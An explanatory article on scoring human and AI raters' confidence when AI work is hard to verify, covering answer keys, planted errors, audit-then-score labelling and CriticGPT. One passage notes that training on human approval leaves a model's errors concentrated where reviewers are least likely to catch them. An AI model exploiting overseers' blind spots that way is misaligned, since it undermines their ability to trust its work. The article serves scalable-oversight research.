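# Finding the Correct Answers Needed to Test Raters' Confidence on Hard-to-Verify AI Work

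## Why scoring a rater's confidence requires correct answers

Companies that build or use AI systems rely on raters, who are people or sometimes other AI models, to judge outputs such as answers, reports and code. A rater gives each output a verdict, such as "correct" or "flawed", and can also state how sure they are. If a rater tends to be sure when right and unsure when wrong, an ability psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, a company can act on the sure verdicts and send the others to someone else. Psychologists have long measured this ability in experiments on perception and memory, where the experimenter knows the right answer to every question. When AI work is hard to check, nobody may know the right answer. The auditor, whoever wants to score the rater, then has to find an answer key, a record of which verdict counts as right on each item.

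### One answer, two questions

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology firm use an AI agent to find out how much a family would save over four visits a year by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web on a user's behalf. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one, and only three of those six people noticed.

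In a later experiment, the same researchers showed twelve new participants a set of finished answers to web-research questions. Half of the answers were correct. Each participant replied yes or no to "Is this result correct?" and then rated their confidence in that reply from 1 to 7.

A rater's confidence rating applies to their verdict on the agent's answer, not to the answer itself. A rater who calls a wrong answer wrong has given a right verdict, and high confidence is then a good sign. The correctness label is the auditor's mark of "right" or "wrong" on the verdict after checking it against the answer key. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, warn against confusing metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones, with the familiar machine learning use of ROC AUC, which measures how well a number separates positive items from negative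 ones. A rater's confidence can separate right verdicts from wrong ones very well without being any higher on good outputs than on bad ones.

The experiment compared Magentic-UI's usual display, a long list of the agent's steps, with a new display that also showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The table sorts the verdicts by both questions. The counts follow from the accuracies and average confidences that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

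| Agent's answer | Rater's verdict | Correctness label | Usual display: verdicts (mean confidence) | New display: verdicts (mean confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | "Flawed" | Right | 13 (3.54) | 13 (4.23) |
| Flawed | "Correct" | Wrong | 11 (3.64) | 11 (4.82) |
| Correct | "Correct" | Right | 22 (5.05) | 24 (4.71) |
| Correct | "Flawed" | Wrong | 2 (1.50) | 0 |

Without an answer key, an auditor would see only that average confidence rose from 4.17 with the usual display to 4.60 with the new one, which looks like an improvement. The key shows that confidence in right verdicts hardly moved (4.49 to 4.54), while confidence in wrong verdicts rose from 3.31 to 4.82. Low confidence therefore gave some warning of a mistake with the usual display but none with the new one. The size of this change is very uncertain because the averages for wrong verdicts are based on only 13 and 11 verdicts,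 but nobody could have suspected the change from the ratings alone.

Even for questions this ordinary, deciding on the correct answers required judgment. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, the maximum or the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. In another of their studies, which offered "Insufficient information to confirm" as a third reply, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues realised partway through that this reply was defensible for several tasks, and the first author had to decide which ones before the analysis.

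### The scores, and where the answer key enters

AUROC2 is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC2 = (pairs in which the right verdict has more confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number of right verdicts × number of wrong verdicts)

A value of 1 means that every right verdict has a higher confidence rating than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. The name stands for "area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic" and comes from an equivalent calculation, which *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes. For each cut-off, ratings at or above it count as high confidence. The curve plots the share of right verdicts that pass each cut-off against the share of wrong verdicts that pass it, and the measure is the area under that curve. "Type 2" refers to a judgment about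 one's own judgment, whereas the judgment about the item is "type 1".

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) gives figures for 33 language models that answered exam questions and stated their confidence. One model scored 0.71 overall, 0.89 on applied subjects, and 0.49 on natural science, which is no better than chance.

AUROC2 is calculated only from the rater's confidence in each verdict and whether that verdict is labeled correct, so it can be computed with any answer key, even a wrong one. In *Measurement of metacognition of emotional dimensions*, people judged whether pictures were pleasant or unpleasant, and a response counted as incorrect when it differed from the picture's standard ratings. Someone who sincerely found a "pleasant" picture unpleasant was therefore marked wrong. The resulting AUROC2 measures whether confidence tracks agreement with other people's feelings.

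The next score, d′ ("d-prime"), leaves confidence aside and measures how well a rater tells flawed outputs from correct ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of flawed outputs that the rater calls flawed, F is the share of correct outputs that the rater calls flawed, and z converts a share into a distance in standard deviations on a bell curve. Pooling the twelve people who saw the usual display into a single rater gives H = 13/24 and F = 2/24, so d′ = z(13/24) − z(2/24) = 0.105 − (−1.383) = 1.49. A rater who guessed would score 0. With the new display, F is zero and z(0) is infinite, so d′ has no finite value without a correction, a common problem in small samples. The answer key is needed before any verdict is counted, because it sorts the outputs into flawed and correct.

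The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of how flawed it looks. Impressions of correct and of flawed outputs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their peaks. The rater says "flawed" when the impression passes some threshold, and an ideal observer is more confident the further the impression lies from that threshold. In this model, d′ and the threshold together determine how well an ideal observer's confidence could separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

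Meta-d′ turns this reasoning round. An analyst takes the rater's actual confidence ratings and searches for the d′ that an ideal observer would have needed to produce them. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, write the search as a maximum-likelihood problem:

meta-d′ = the value that makes the observed confidence ratings most probable, with the threshold, relative to d′, held where the rater's verdicts put it

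M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that the rater's confidence draws on all the information behind the verdicts. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of that information is lost by the time the rater gives a confidence rating. Both parts of the ratio, meta-d′ and d′, require the answer key. The key is used to sort the outputs for d′ and to separate right decisions from wrong ones for meta-d′. *HMeta-d*, which presents a Bayesian version of the meta-d′ fit, explains that the fit uses the distribution of confidence ratings for right decisions and for wrong ones.

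A ratio is useful because raw sensitivity depends heavily on how hard the task is. Someone who only guesses is right by chance, so no amount of self-knowledge could identify which of their verdicts are right. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on existing data from perception and similar two-choice experiments. From the hardest to the easiest conditions, AUROC2 rose by about 2.3 standard deviations and meta-d′ by about 2.5, while M-ratio fell by about 0.2. The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Servajean and Servajean found that the language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUROC2 but a lower M-ratio when classifying the sentiment of sentences than Mistral-Medium-2508 had when telling spoken from written sentences. But M-ratio is very unstable when d′ is close to zero, and it assumes a choice between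 two verdicts. Analysts can extend it to open-ended questions by marking each answer right or wrong, but its underlying assumptions may then fail.

The last tool is a plot. The confidence–accuracy curve shows, for each level of confidence, how often the rater was right:

accuracy at confidence k = right verdicts given with confidence k ÷ all verdicts given with confidence k

When raters express confidence as a percentage, the same plot shows calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and the actual share of right verdicts. The correct answers determine the numerator of that share, the number of verdicts that were right. Fleming and Lau give the usual summary of calibration, which squares the gap between the stated percentage and the actual accuracy at each level and averages the result over all verdicts. Metacognitive sensitivity is only the tendency of right verdicts to get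 more confidence than wrong ones. In an example from Servajean and Servajean, a rater who gives 100% to every right verdict and 99% to every wrong one has perfect sensitivity and terrible calibration.

### Six verdicts and one changed answer

A single entry in the answer key can change a rater's score a lot, as a small example shows. A rater gives six verdicts. Four are right, with confidence 90, 80, 70 and 60, and two are wrong, with confidence 75 and 55. Pairing each right verdict with each wrong one gives 4 × 2 = 8 pairs. The right verdicts at 90 and 80 have higher confidence than both wrong ones, while those at 70 and 60 have higher confidence than only the one at 55. The right verdict has the higher confidence in six of the eight pairs, so AUROC2 is 6/8 = 0.75, a respectable score.

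If the answer key changes only for the 90 item, the rater's work and confidence stay the same, but the right verdicts are now those at 80, 70 and 60, and the wrong ones are those at 90, 75 and 55. Pairing each right verdict with each wrong one gives nine pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in four of them, two with the 80 and one each with the 70 and the 60, so AUROC2 drops to 4/9 = 0.44, slightly worse than chance. The top of the confidence–accuracy curve also falls, because only one of the two verdicts at 80 and above is now right, instead of both.

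| Answer key | Confidence in right verdicts | Confidence in wrong verdicts | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90, 80, 70, 60 | 75, 55 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Changed on the 90 item | 80, 70, 60 | 90, 75, 55 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Changed on the 60 item | 90, 80, 70 | 75, 60, 55 | 8/9 = 0.89 |

The last row shows that mistakes in an answer key can make a rater look better. If the key's entry for the 60 item changes instead, the same rater looks excellent. In a sample of hundreds of items, one wrong entry would matter far less, but errors concentrated in a particular kind of item would not cancel out.

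Samples need to be fairly large in any case. Rahnev split each person's trials into two halves and checked whether the halves gave similar scores. The correlation between halves averaged 0.86 across the 17 measures with 100 trials, but only 0.42 with 50. The recommended minimum for comparing people is 100 trials per person, so an audit of raters needs at least 100 items with trustworthy answers.

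### Why the auditor has the rater's problem

For some AI work, 100 correct answers would be easy to get, even if the work is very long. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof. Human experts only had to confirm that the hypothesis was stated correctly.

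An item's checkability is how readily someone can establish its answer with the time, tools and knowledge at hand. It depends a great deal on whether a bounded check exists, such as substituting a solution back into an equation to confirm it. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on AI in university mathematics, argues that the tasks for which AI is most useful have no such check, and that for these tasks "verification collapses back into full competence", meaning the checker must be able to do the work. Ordinary software falls somewhere in between. Programmers write unit tests, short programs that try the code on chosen inputs, but *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that these scale poorly in real use and may not suit the task or the user's expertise.

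When no test is available, length, specialist content and scattered evidence all make work harder to check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and outputs a yes or no for each law the company may have broken. Checking even one of these one-word answers takes legal knowledge and a search through the records for facts that may be far apart, and a "no" is reliable only if the search was thorough. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes similar difficulties with AI-written research reports. Verifying one claim can take hours, one report can contain hundreds of claims, and the job becomes much harder when experts move even slightly outside their own topic. At two hours a claim, an expert would need five working weeks to produce correct answers for 100 claims.

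To check a rater's verdict, an auditor has to find out whether the output was correct, which is the question the rater struggled with. More time helps only if time was what the rater lacked. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They add that training on human approval concentrates a model's remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If the rater confidently calls an output correct and the auditor misses the same mistake, the auditor marks the verdict as right and the rater's score wrongly goes up. Using several judges does not solve this because, as Huang and colleagues point out, agreement does not reveal errors that all the judges make. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned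 Human Supervision* (2025) raises the same difficulty for testing AI systems themselves, as experts specialise ever more narrowly and there may be no known answer or automatic check.

Auditors can at least partly solve this problem if they have an advantage that the rater lacks, and there are three main ways to get one. The first is to mix gold items into the rater's work. Auditors know the answers to these in advance because they planted an error or chose something easy to confirm, but gold items may be unlike the real items that the audit is about. The second is adjudication, in which experts examine the evidence on an item or resolve a disagreement about it. The third is a sandwiching experiment. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a task on which the model is more capable than the people judging it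 but less capable than experts, so the experts or existing labels can supply the answers.

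## Hidden known-answer claims in AI research reports

Deep-research systems are AI agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. Huang and colleagues set out to build a benchmark, a standard set of test items, for software that checks the claims in such reports. A benchmark needs an answer key, which researchers usually create by asking experts and treating their verdicts as correct. To measure how often the experts were right, Huang and colleagues mixed claims with known answers in with the others the experts checked.

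A pilot had already shown that a second expert would not settle which answers were correct, because second annotators from slightly outside a report's topic tended to defer to the first. This raised agreement without improving the answers.

For the main study, the researchers recruited PhD students who had published as first authors in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health or engineering management. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty. Three deep-research systems produced reports on these questions, and each student picked the report from each system that they felt most confident about checking. The test set holds 15 reports, three per student, so there were five students.

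The researchers sampled about 40 one-sentence claims from each report. A student judged whether the published literature supported each claim, contradicted it or left it inconclusive, and one bad part was enough to fail the whole claim. The researchers scored both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported". The students were qualified and worked on reports they had chosen themselves. They also had a good reason to be careful, because they knew their work contained hidden tests that they had to pass to earn full pay, which averaged about $30 an hour.

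### Making the hidden claims

The researchers made false claims by editing errors into real sentences from the reports. To match the errors that deep-research systems make unprompted, they first listed 22 types of error based on failures they had seen in the pilot. Collection errors concern the sources, such as an invented paper or a finding credited to the wrong authors. Analysis errors distort what the sources contain, for instance by changing a number or presenting a correlation as a cause. Generalization errors go beyond the evidence, often by dropping a qualifier.

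One of the edited sentences comes from a report on "grit", or perseverance, in language learning. The original sentence described a study of 245 people using the Duolingo app and listed grit, age and motivation among the influences on how well they did in listening tests. The edited version made grit the primary factor, "with little influence from motivation or age", but kept the same study, number of learners and citation. A student could catch the error by opening the cited study, but probably not by judging whether the sentence sounded plausible.

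The researchers only had to confirm that their change had introduced an error, which takes much less knowledge than finding out whether an untouched sentence is true. However, an edit is sure to produce a false sentence only if the original was faithful to its source. If a deep-research system had already mixed up the citations for two findings, swapping them would correct the mistake. The researchers checked every edit by hand, which should have caught most such cases.

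True claims were harder to find, because editing a sentence to make it true requires already knowing the facts. The researchers instead looked for narrow claims with an explicit citation, such as a specific statistic, and avoided broad ones, such as that some method is the state of the art. A language model checked that the cited source supported each claim, and a person then confirmed that it did and that the claim was narrow.

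This check is weaker than the study's own definition of "supported", which requires that no equally credible source contradict the claim. Huang and colleagues give an example from SciFact, an older dataset of scientific claims. In its answer key, the claim that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events is marked true, because the abstract supplied with the claim reported no increase. Newer studies with longer follow-up have reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Later studies are less likely to overturn a narrow statistic.

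About a month after the main work, the researchers showed the students the hidden claims, explained how they had made each one and asked whether the students agreed with the intended answer. The students agreed in 142 of 143 cases (99.3%). The check was not blind, and an error is easy to accept once someone has pointed it out. But many of the students' own verdicts were wrong according to the answer key, so they had some reason to object to it. Errors in this key are probably too rare to affect a rater's score much.

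### Confident experts, 61% accuracy

Without AI help, the students gave the right verdict on 60.8% of the hidden claims, or 87 of 143. They also marked themselves as certain, confident or uncertain on every claim, and Huang and colleagues note that this result came "despite high self-reported confidence".

The study therefore collected everything needed to calculate AUROC2, but Huang and colleagues do not report it. The calculation would take only six numbers, the counts of right and wrong verdicts at each of the three confidence levels. Knowing that confidence was high overall is no substitute. Suppose the students had marked 130 verdicts "certain" and 13 "uncertain". When raters use only two levels, the formula for AUROC2 reduces to:

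AUROC2 = ½ + ½ × (share of right verdicts at the higher level − share of wrong verdicts at the higher level)

If all 13 uncertain verdicts were among the 56 wrong ones, AUROC2 would be 0.62, and the students' doubts would have been a useful warning. If all 13 were among the 87 right ones, AUROC2 would be 0.43. Average confidence is the same in both cases. High confidence with 61% accuracy suggests poor calibration, but it doesn't show whether the students were any less sure when they were wrong.

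The six counts would also pool the five students. If one student were certain of everything and usually right, and another uncertain of everything and often wrong, their combined AUROC2 would look good even though neither could tell their own right verdicts from their wrong ones. Scoring each student separately avoids this but leaves about 29 hidden claims per student, far fewer than the 100 Rahnev recommends. M-ratio would be even harder to estimate, because it depends on how often a student wrongly rejects true claims, and each student saw fewer than five true hidden claims on average.

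### Five false claims in every six

The experts scored 60.8%, but a rater who answered "unsupported" every time, without reading anything, would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the test set were false by design. That share is slightly higher than the four-to-one ratio of false to true claims that the researchers had planned.

Most claims in the test set that were not deliberately made false are true, and 27.0% of them have a final label of "unsupported." That share is probably higher than in an ordinary report, because when sampling, the researchers favoured claims that were central to a report's argument and gave extra weight to claims that an automatic fact-checker had already marked as unsupported.

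A hypothetical rater shows how much the mix of true and false claims matters. This rater catches 55% of false claims and passes 91% of true ones, whatever the mix. The rater marks every "unsupported" verdict as certain, because it rests on a specific problem, and every "supported" verdict as only confident, because failing to find a problem is weaker evidence.

| | Hidden claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
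| Share of claims that are false | 84% | 27% |
| False claims caught | 55% | 55% |
| True claims passed | 91% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 61% | 81% |
| Right verdicts marked "certain" | 76% | 18% |
| Wrong verdicts marked "certain" | 4% | 35% |
| AUROC2 | 0.86 | 0.42 |

The rater's accuracy is 0.84 × 55% + 0.16 × 91% = 61% on the hidden claims and 0.27 × 55% + 0.73 × 91% = 81% on the other mix. Huang and colleagues report a single accuracy for true and false claims together, so we can't tell whether the students resembled this rater. But at most 23 of the 87 right verdicts can have been on true claims, so the students caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 planted errors and missed at least 33. The finding that specialists overlook many subtle errors in their own field therefore stands. However, the students' error rate on the real claims could easily be half the 39% found on the hidden ones.

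The change in AUROC2 is more serious for an audit of confidence. On the hidden claims, nearly all the rater's right verdicts come from catching errors and nearly all the wrong ones from missing them, so a rater who is surer of "unsupported" verdicts appears to know very well when they are right. On the other mix, most right verdicts come from passing true claims, and the same rater scores below chance. A rater who is surer of "supported" verdicts would score 0.14 on the hidden claims and 0.58 on the other mix.

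An auditor could remove the effect of the mix by scoring the "supported" and "unsupported" verdicts separately. This hypothetical rater would then score 0.5 on both, because their confidence adds nothing to the verdict. But they wrongly reject only two of the 23 true hidden claims, which is too few mistakes to score. Reweighting the hidden claims to match the 27% has the same weakness, because each true claim would count about 14 times as much as each false one. Hiding more true claims is a better solution.

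Even if the proportions matched, edited claims would still differ in kind from real ones, which is a general problem with gold items. An edited sentence usually conflicts with one source that the rater can open, whereas some real claims are unsupported because no adequate source exists. One report called reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, "the most promising approach" for scheduling construction projects under uncertainty. The expert reviewed recent surveys, found no such consensus, and marked the claim inconclusive. Reaching that verdict required a search of the field, but checking the Duolingo sentence required only one paper.

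### Experts as judges of a dispute

Huang and colleagues responded to the low accuracy with a procedure they call audit-then-score. It starts with the experts' labels. An AI fact-checker then checks the same claims, and wherever its verdict differs from the current label, it must submit evidence and a written argument. An auditor compares this argument with the reasons for the existing label and changes the label if the new case is stronger. The fact-checker gets its score only after these changes.

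The students audited their earlier verdicts against three fact-checking agents in turn. The first was SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The second was the researchers' own DeepFact-Eval, also on GPT-4.1, and the third was DeepFact-Eval on the stronger GPT-5. The researchers did not tell the students how good each agent was, and warned them that both the agents' and the students' verdicts contained mistakes. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second, and 90.9% after the third.

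The next table follows the hidden claims through the first audit. The counts come from the percentages that the researchers give.

| Student at first | Agent | Student after the audit | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
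| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |

The agent corrected students on 32 of the 40 claims where only the agent was right, and misled them on 4 of the 23 where only the student was right. Student and agent together did better than either alone; the agent alone was right on 104 claims, or 73%.

Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account of the project for a general audience, attributes the improvement to the change of task. An expert working from scratch has to find and interpret the evidence, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases. This explanation is plausible, and the 19 claims on which students resisted a wrong agent suggest that they were weighing the arguments. But the students were also looking at the same claims for a second, third and fourth time, and the study had no group that looked again without an agent.

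The mix of items matters here too, because students who had only become more suspicious would also have scored higher. The final score of 90.9% is 130 right verdicts. Only 23 claims were true, so at least 107 of those verdicts were on false claims, which means the students had learned to catch at least 89% of the planted errors. But they could have passed anywhere from 10 to all 23 of the true claims, so the score is weak evidence that they were not rejecting good work.

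The whole benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or roughly 25 minutes a claim. That total also includes 323 computer science claims that the researchers' own team labeled. On the test set, the first round of checking used 65.5% of the expert time. The three audits used 21.1%, 7.7% and 5.7%, as the number of claims that needed attention fell from 621 in the first round to 361, 247 and then 182. The agents cost little by comparison, at $0.62 a claim for SmolAgents and $1.16 for DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1. The researchers also used the data to simulate the students auditing only some of the disputes. Auditing a random three-quarters in each round would still have brought accuracy to 89.5%, but auditing a quarter would have brought it only to 76.2%.

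### Labels that a model helped to write

Testing raters on all 621 audited labels, instead of only the 143 hidden claims, is a problem because an AI model influenced which labels changed, and raters are there to judge the work of AI models. The audited labels do have advantages. There are more of them, they cover real work, and they are probably much better than what the students produced unaided.

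The procedure reopens a claim only when the agent disagrees with the current label. In the first audit, the student and the agent agreed on 80 of the hidden claims, and both were wrong on 16 of them, so those 16 mistakes remained after the round. Shared mistakes like these would go undetected on the real claims, which have no known answers to check against.

Medical statisticians know this problem from evaluating new diagnostic tests against an imperfect older one. They call re-examining only the cases where the two tests disagree "discrepant resolution". The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, tells manufacturers not to use results revised this way, because the revision assumes without evidence that the tests are right whenever they agree. The FDA says that to get unbiased estimates, investigators must settle the disagreements with a trustworthy standard and also apply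 it to at least some of the cases where the tests agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a gold standard, also finds that experts typically advise against discrepant resolution because its estimates are biased.

Huang and colleagues' work on other datasets shows how the bias arises. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with SciFact's answer key on 29 of 188 claims. The researchers re-examined those 29 and found that for 12, the evidence supplied with the claim did not justify the label. Experts could settle ten of the other 17, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on four of those ten. Extrapolating from these results, the researchers raised the agent's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. Many of the corrections may well be right, but nobody re-examined the 159 claims on which the agent and the key agreed, so the exercise could only raise the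 agent's score.

The FDA also warns against comparing a new test with a standard that the same test helped to produce. DeepFact-Eval challenged labels in the second and third audits, then scored 83.4% against the resulting labels. GPT-Researcher, the best of the earlier systems, was never used to challenge labels and scored 69.1%. DeepFact-Eval's role in revising the labels may explain some of the 14-point gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated updates can fit the labels to the reasoning style of the agents involved, and plan to have experts recheck the benchmark whenever updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts.

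Another danger is that a model's suggestions can change both what human raters decide and how confident they feel. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers assign themes to quotes from community conversations, some about vaccination in New York. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model and others saw none. On the New York quotes, workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers at the end of the task. The overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's suggestions rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% with them. When the researchers used the assisted workers' labels as the answer key, GPT-4's average F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) rose from 0.47 to 0.79, even though GPT-4's own labels had not changed.

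This was a subjective task for people without special training, but experts can be swayed too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. The students in the DeepFact study seem to have been swayed less, perhaps because they had committed to a verdict before they saw the agent's and had to compare evidence instead of accepting or rejecting a bare label.

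Suppose a rater works with suggestions from the same model that helped revise the answer key. The suggestions make the rater more confident and move their verdicts closer to the model's, and many of those verdicts match the key. AUROC2 can therefore rise even if the rater is no better at telling when they are right. A rater who confidently spots an error that both the model and the original expert missed is marked wrong, which lowers the score.

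The hidden claims are much safer for testing raters, because the answers to the false ones come from the researchers' edits rather than anyone's opinion. An auditor who also needs real claims could use the audited labels to test raters who have had no contact with the models involved, if independent experts check a random sample of the claims on which expert and model agreed. Testing the students requires a different answer key, because they gave the labels.

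The hidden items also have to be hard enough to reveal a model's influence on raters. Schroeder and colleagues mixed in check questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier annotators had agreed. Workers failed 11.6% of these checks, with no significant difference between those who saw the model's suggestions and those who did not, even though the suggestions greatly changed the labels on the rest of the work.

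## Errors planted in model-written code and solutions

An auditor who plants an error in code or a worked solution only has to confirm that the edit broke something, as with Huang and colleagues' edited sentences. For code, this can take seconds. If the program gave the right output for some input before the edit and gives a wrong one afterwards, the edited program is flawed. Correct items again have to come from elsewhere, because unedited answers may contain their own errors.

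### Bugs written to get past a critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to comment on problems in ChatGPT's answers, mainly Python code. The models are long out of date, but the study's method of obtaining bugs is still useful. To test whether critiques found real problems, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. Raters could then compare a critique with the description and score whether it included the bug, from 1 ("definitely missed") to 7 ("definitely included"). They agreed more on this score than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

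McAleese and colleagues also asked contractors to check that a model critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries. If the critic finds a bug with probability p on each try, the bug passes this check with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic finds 90% of the time has a 27% chance of passing, and one that it finds half the time has an 88% chance. The rule removes many obvious bugs but barely separates moderately subtle ones from very subtle ones. The researchers did not enforce it strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for the critics and for themselves.

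Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the altered answers. They could run the code and took about 50 minutes per answer, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT did. Their misses could be counted only because the bugs had been planted. McAleese and colleagues attribute the misses first to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

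### Bugs that someone had already caught

The study had a second set of bugs, which ChatGPT had produced by itself. They came from programming answers where a rater had given a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

| | Inserted bugs | Detected bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the error | A paid contractor | ChatGPT |
| Condition for inclusion | A critic should miss it in at least one of three tries | A rater had noticed and described it |
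| Difficulty for people | Harder | Easier |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| Main weakness | Unlike the errors models usually make | Leaves out errors that raters overlook |

The detected bugs are natural, but they are a biased sample of natural bugs. Suppose a model's work contains 100 obvious bugs and 100 subtle ones, and raters catch 80% of the obvious bugs and 20% of the subtle ones. A collection of the caught bugs will hold 80 obvious ones and 20 subtle ones. New raters with the same skill would catch 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 of these 100 bugs, but only half of all 200. An auditor who used the collection would overestimate the raters' skill and learn almost nothing about how confident they are when they miss a subtle bug.

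The kinds of error in such a collection also depend on who caught them. *PROBE* (2026) sorts software bugs into 33 types and compares those that AI coding agents find with those that human maintainers fix. The agents find relatively more local faults, such as a wrong comparison, while the maintainers' fixes more often concern inputs that the program handles incompletely. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which describes a test with 100 errors planted in research papers, suggests correcting for missed errors. If reviewers catch only 10% of some type of error, the estimated total is ten times the number they found. This correction cannot help with errors that nobody catches, and seven of the 100 were missed by every system in the test. The catch rates would also come from planted errors, which may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones of the same type.

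Where a test suite exists, researchers can use it to find errors a model made on its own, without relying on anyone to notice them. In a smaller experiment, McAleese and colleagues sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard competition problems and used a test suite to pair a solution that passed with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running any code. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early model did not help significantly. This method can't be used for most hard-to-verify work, because it has no test suite.

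### Second looks at "flawless" answers

Unedited answers that raters approve of can still contain serious problems, so they are a risky source of correct items. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on a large set of ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called "flawless". Whenever the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise, second raters who saw no critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

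The 24% figure covers only the "flawless" answers that the critic flagged, and the researchers do not report how many it flagged. If it flagged half of the answers, the confirmed serious errors would affect 12% of the whole set; if it flagged a tenth, they would affect 2.4%. Nobody reviewed the remaining answers in this exercise, so any serious errors in them would add to these percentages.

The gap between 24% and 6% has at least two causes. The critic probably picked out worse answers, and its critiques probably helped reviewers see real problems or led them to see problems that weren't there. Having people review the same flagged answers without the critiques would separate these effects. Neither figure is based on an answer key. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, and a contractor could accept one of those or dismiss a real one.

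Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat one rater's approval as proof that an answer is correct. If an auditor used approved answers as gold items labeled correct, some would contain errors that the first rater missed, and raters who found those errors would be marked wrong.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides correct and flawed solutions checked by experts, with notes on where the errors are. Its five datasets contain both planted and natural errors, and cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding, and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. A longer version (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) explains how the researchers made each dataset.

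| Dataset | Where the flaws came from | How the researchers established them |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-4 put a subtle bug into a working program | The program failed test cases |
| Mathematics and related subjects | GPT-4 corrupted an expert's solution | The researchers checked and revised each one |
| Science | GPT-4 drafted a misleading solution, which an expert usually revised | The expert marked the first false step |
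| Medicine | GPT-4's own mistakes on exam questions | The exam's answer key, with clinicians' comments |
| Law, surgery, Lojban | Mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in arguments for an answer | At least two experts objected to the same sentence |

The natural errors were much harder to establish. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, and the researchers set aside 97 of the 319 questions because neither of the two clinicians chose the answer in the exam's key. The researchers had chosen questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, and its solutions were persuasive. A further clinician judged the solution to each of the remaining 222 questions. These clinicians accepted 57 of the 62 correct solutions but rejected only 71 of the 160 flawed ones.

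Even when errors are planted, the question must specify whether raters are judging the final answer or the whole solution. In the mathematics set, four of the corrupted solutions still reached the right final answer despite serious errors in the calculation, so "correct" is the right verdict on them only if raters are judging the final answer.

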